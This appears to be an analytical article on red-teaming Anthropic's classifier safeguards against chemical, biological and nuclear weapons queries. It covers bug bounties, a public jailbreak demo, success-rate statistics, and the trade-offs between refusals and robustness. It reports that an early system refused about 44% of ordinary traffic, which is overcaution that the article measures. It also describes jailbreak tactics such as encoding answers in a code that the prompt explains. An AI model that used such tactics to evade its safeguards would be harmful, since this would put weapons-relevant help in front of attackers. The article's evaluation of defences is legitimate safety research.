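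Disguising the answer can make it worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of these attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The large difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the prompt, so an attacker can no longer rely on a code that the prompt explains. The classifier still can't connect harmless answers from separate conversations or account for what the user has learned elsewhere.

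### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version by paying people to break it. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Based on usage logs, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Each tried to find a single method of getting detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize was $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

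Participants submitted 113 reports. A language model compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as those answers. Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions, but none passed on all ten. When the grader required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five.

The system achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A redesigned version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points over the model alone and used 23.7% more compute. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. But the paper reports no human attacks on this version, so the 4,720 hours of human attacks are evidence about the original system, which would have been impractical to deploy.

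The bounty's rules were much more favorable to the defender than those of the 2018 bird-or-bicycle contest, where one confident mistake would have broken a defense. Attackers in the contest would also have had the model's weights, while bounty participants could only send prompts and read a description of the system. If one mistake had been enough, the prototype would have failed, since even the hardest of the ten questions got a passing answer in four reports, and the easiest did in more than 30. The prototype also wouldn't have qualified for the contest, which required a defense to classify at least 80% of ordinary pictures correctly. But the contest required unanimous human judges, while the bounty used an automated grader. Sharma and colleagues suspect that many answers passed the grader because they were long or covered a harmless version of the question.

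Whether one harmful answer should count as a break depends on what the attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and partial answers are useless. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry with another method. An expert who lacks only one step needs only one answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) raised a similar objection on his blog, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap.

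### A week of public attacks

Anthropic then opened a demo to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, according to The Decoder (2025). It had eight levels about chemical weapons, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that the challenge was to pass them all with one jailbreak. An unofficial summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports 339 active participants and more than 300,000 interactions. It says that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak.

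This outcome is not very surprising, even though the earlier bounty had no winners. If we treat the bounty's 183 active participants as a random sample of attackers, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the success rate. Four people out of 339 is 1.2%. The questions and conditions differed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the bounty result didn't rule out several successes among 339 people. Even one success can be enough, because the person who finds a jailbreak can share it.

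### Later versions

Cunningham and colleagues report bounties for four systems, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. They call a method a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions. The "two-stage" system sends only suspicious exchanges to its larger classifier. The "production" system does the same, but its first stage is a low-compute check on the activations of the model writing the reply.

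| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that passed on all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The four methods that passed on all eight questions against the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own estimates. The one method that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system, and the one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours.

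The fall in refusals is clear progress. In tests on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the production system would have refused one query in 2,000. It needed 3.5% as much computation as the oldest system in the table.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Attackers found about a quarter as many vulnerabilities per attempt in the production system as in the oldest one, but they found only one vulnerability in the production system. If both systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favorable to the production system would occur about 15% of the time. That figure treats attempts as independent, which they aren't, since attackers learn as they go.

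The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system also depends on how "universal" is defined. A footnote in the paper calls a jailbreak universal if it works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The single high-risk vulnerability meets that definition, because it worked on at least six of the eight questions. But the paper's headline result counts only methods that work on all eight.

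Participants in the two-stage system's bounty also found no universal jailbreak, but expert attackers outside the program found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Bounty participants could write whatever they liked, as in the prompt-injection competition run by Nasr and colleagues, so the bounty tested unbounded inputs. But its result covers only what participants found with the time, tools and rewards they had.
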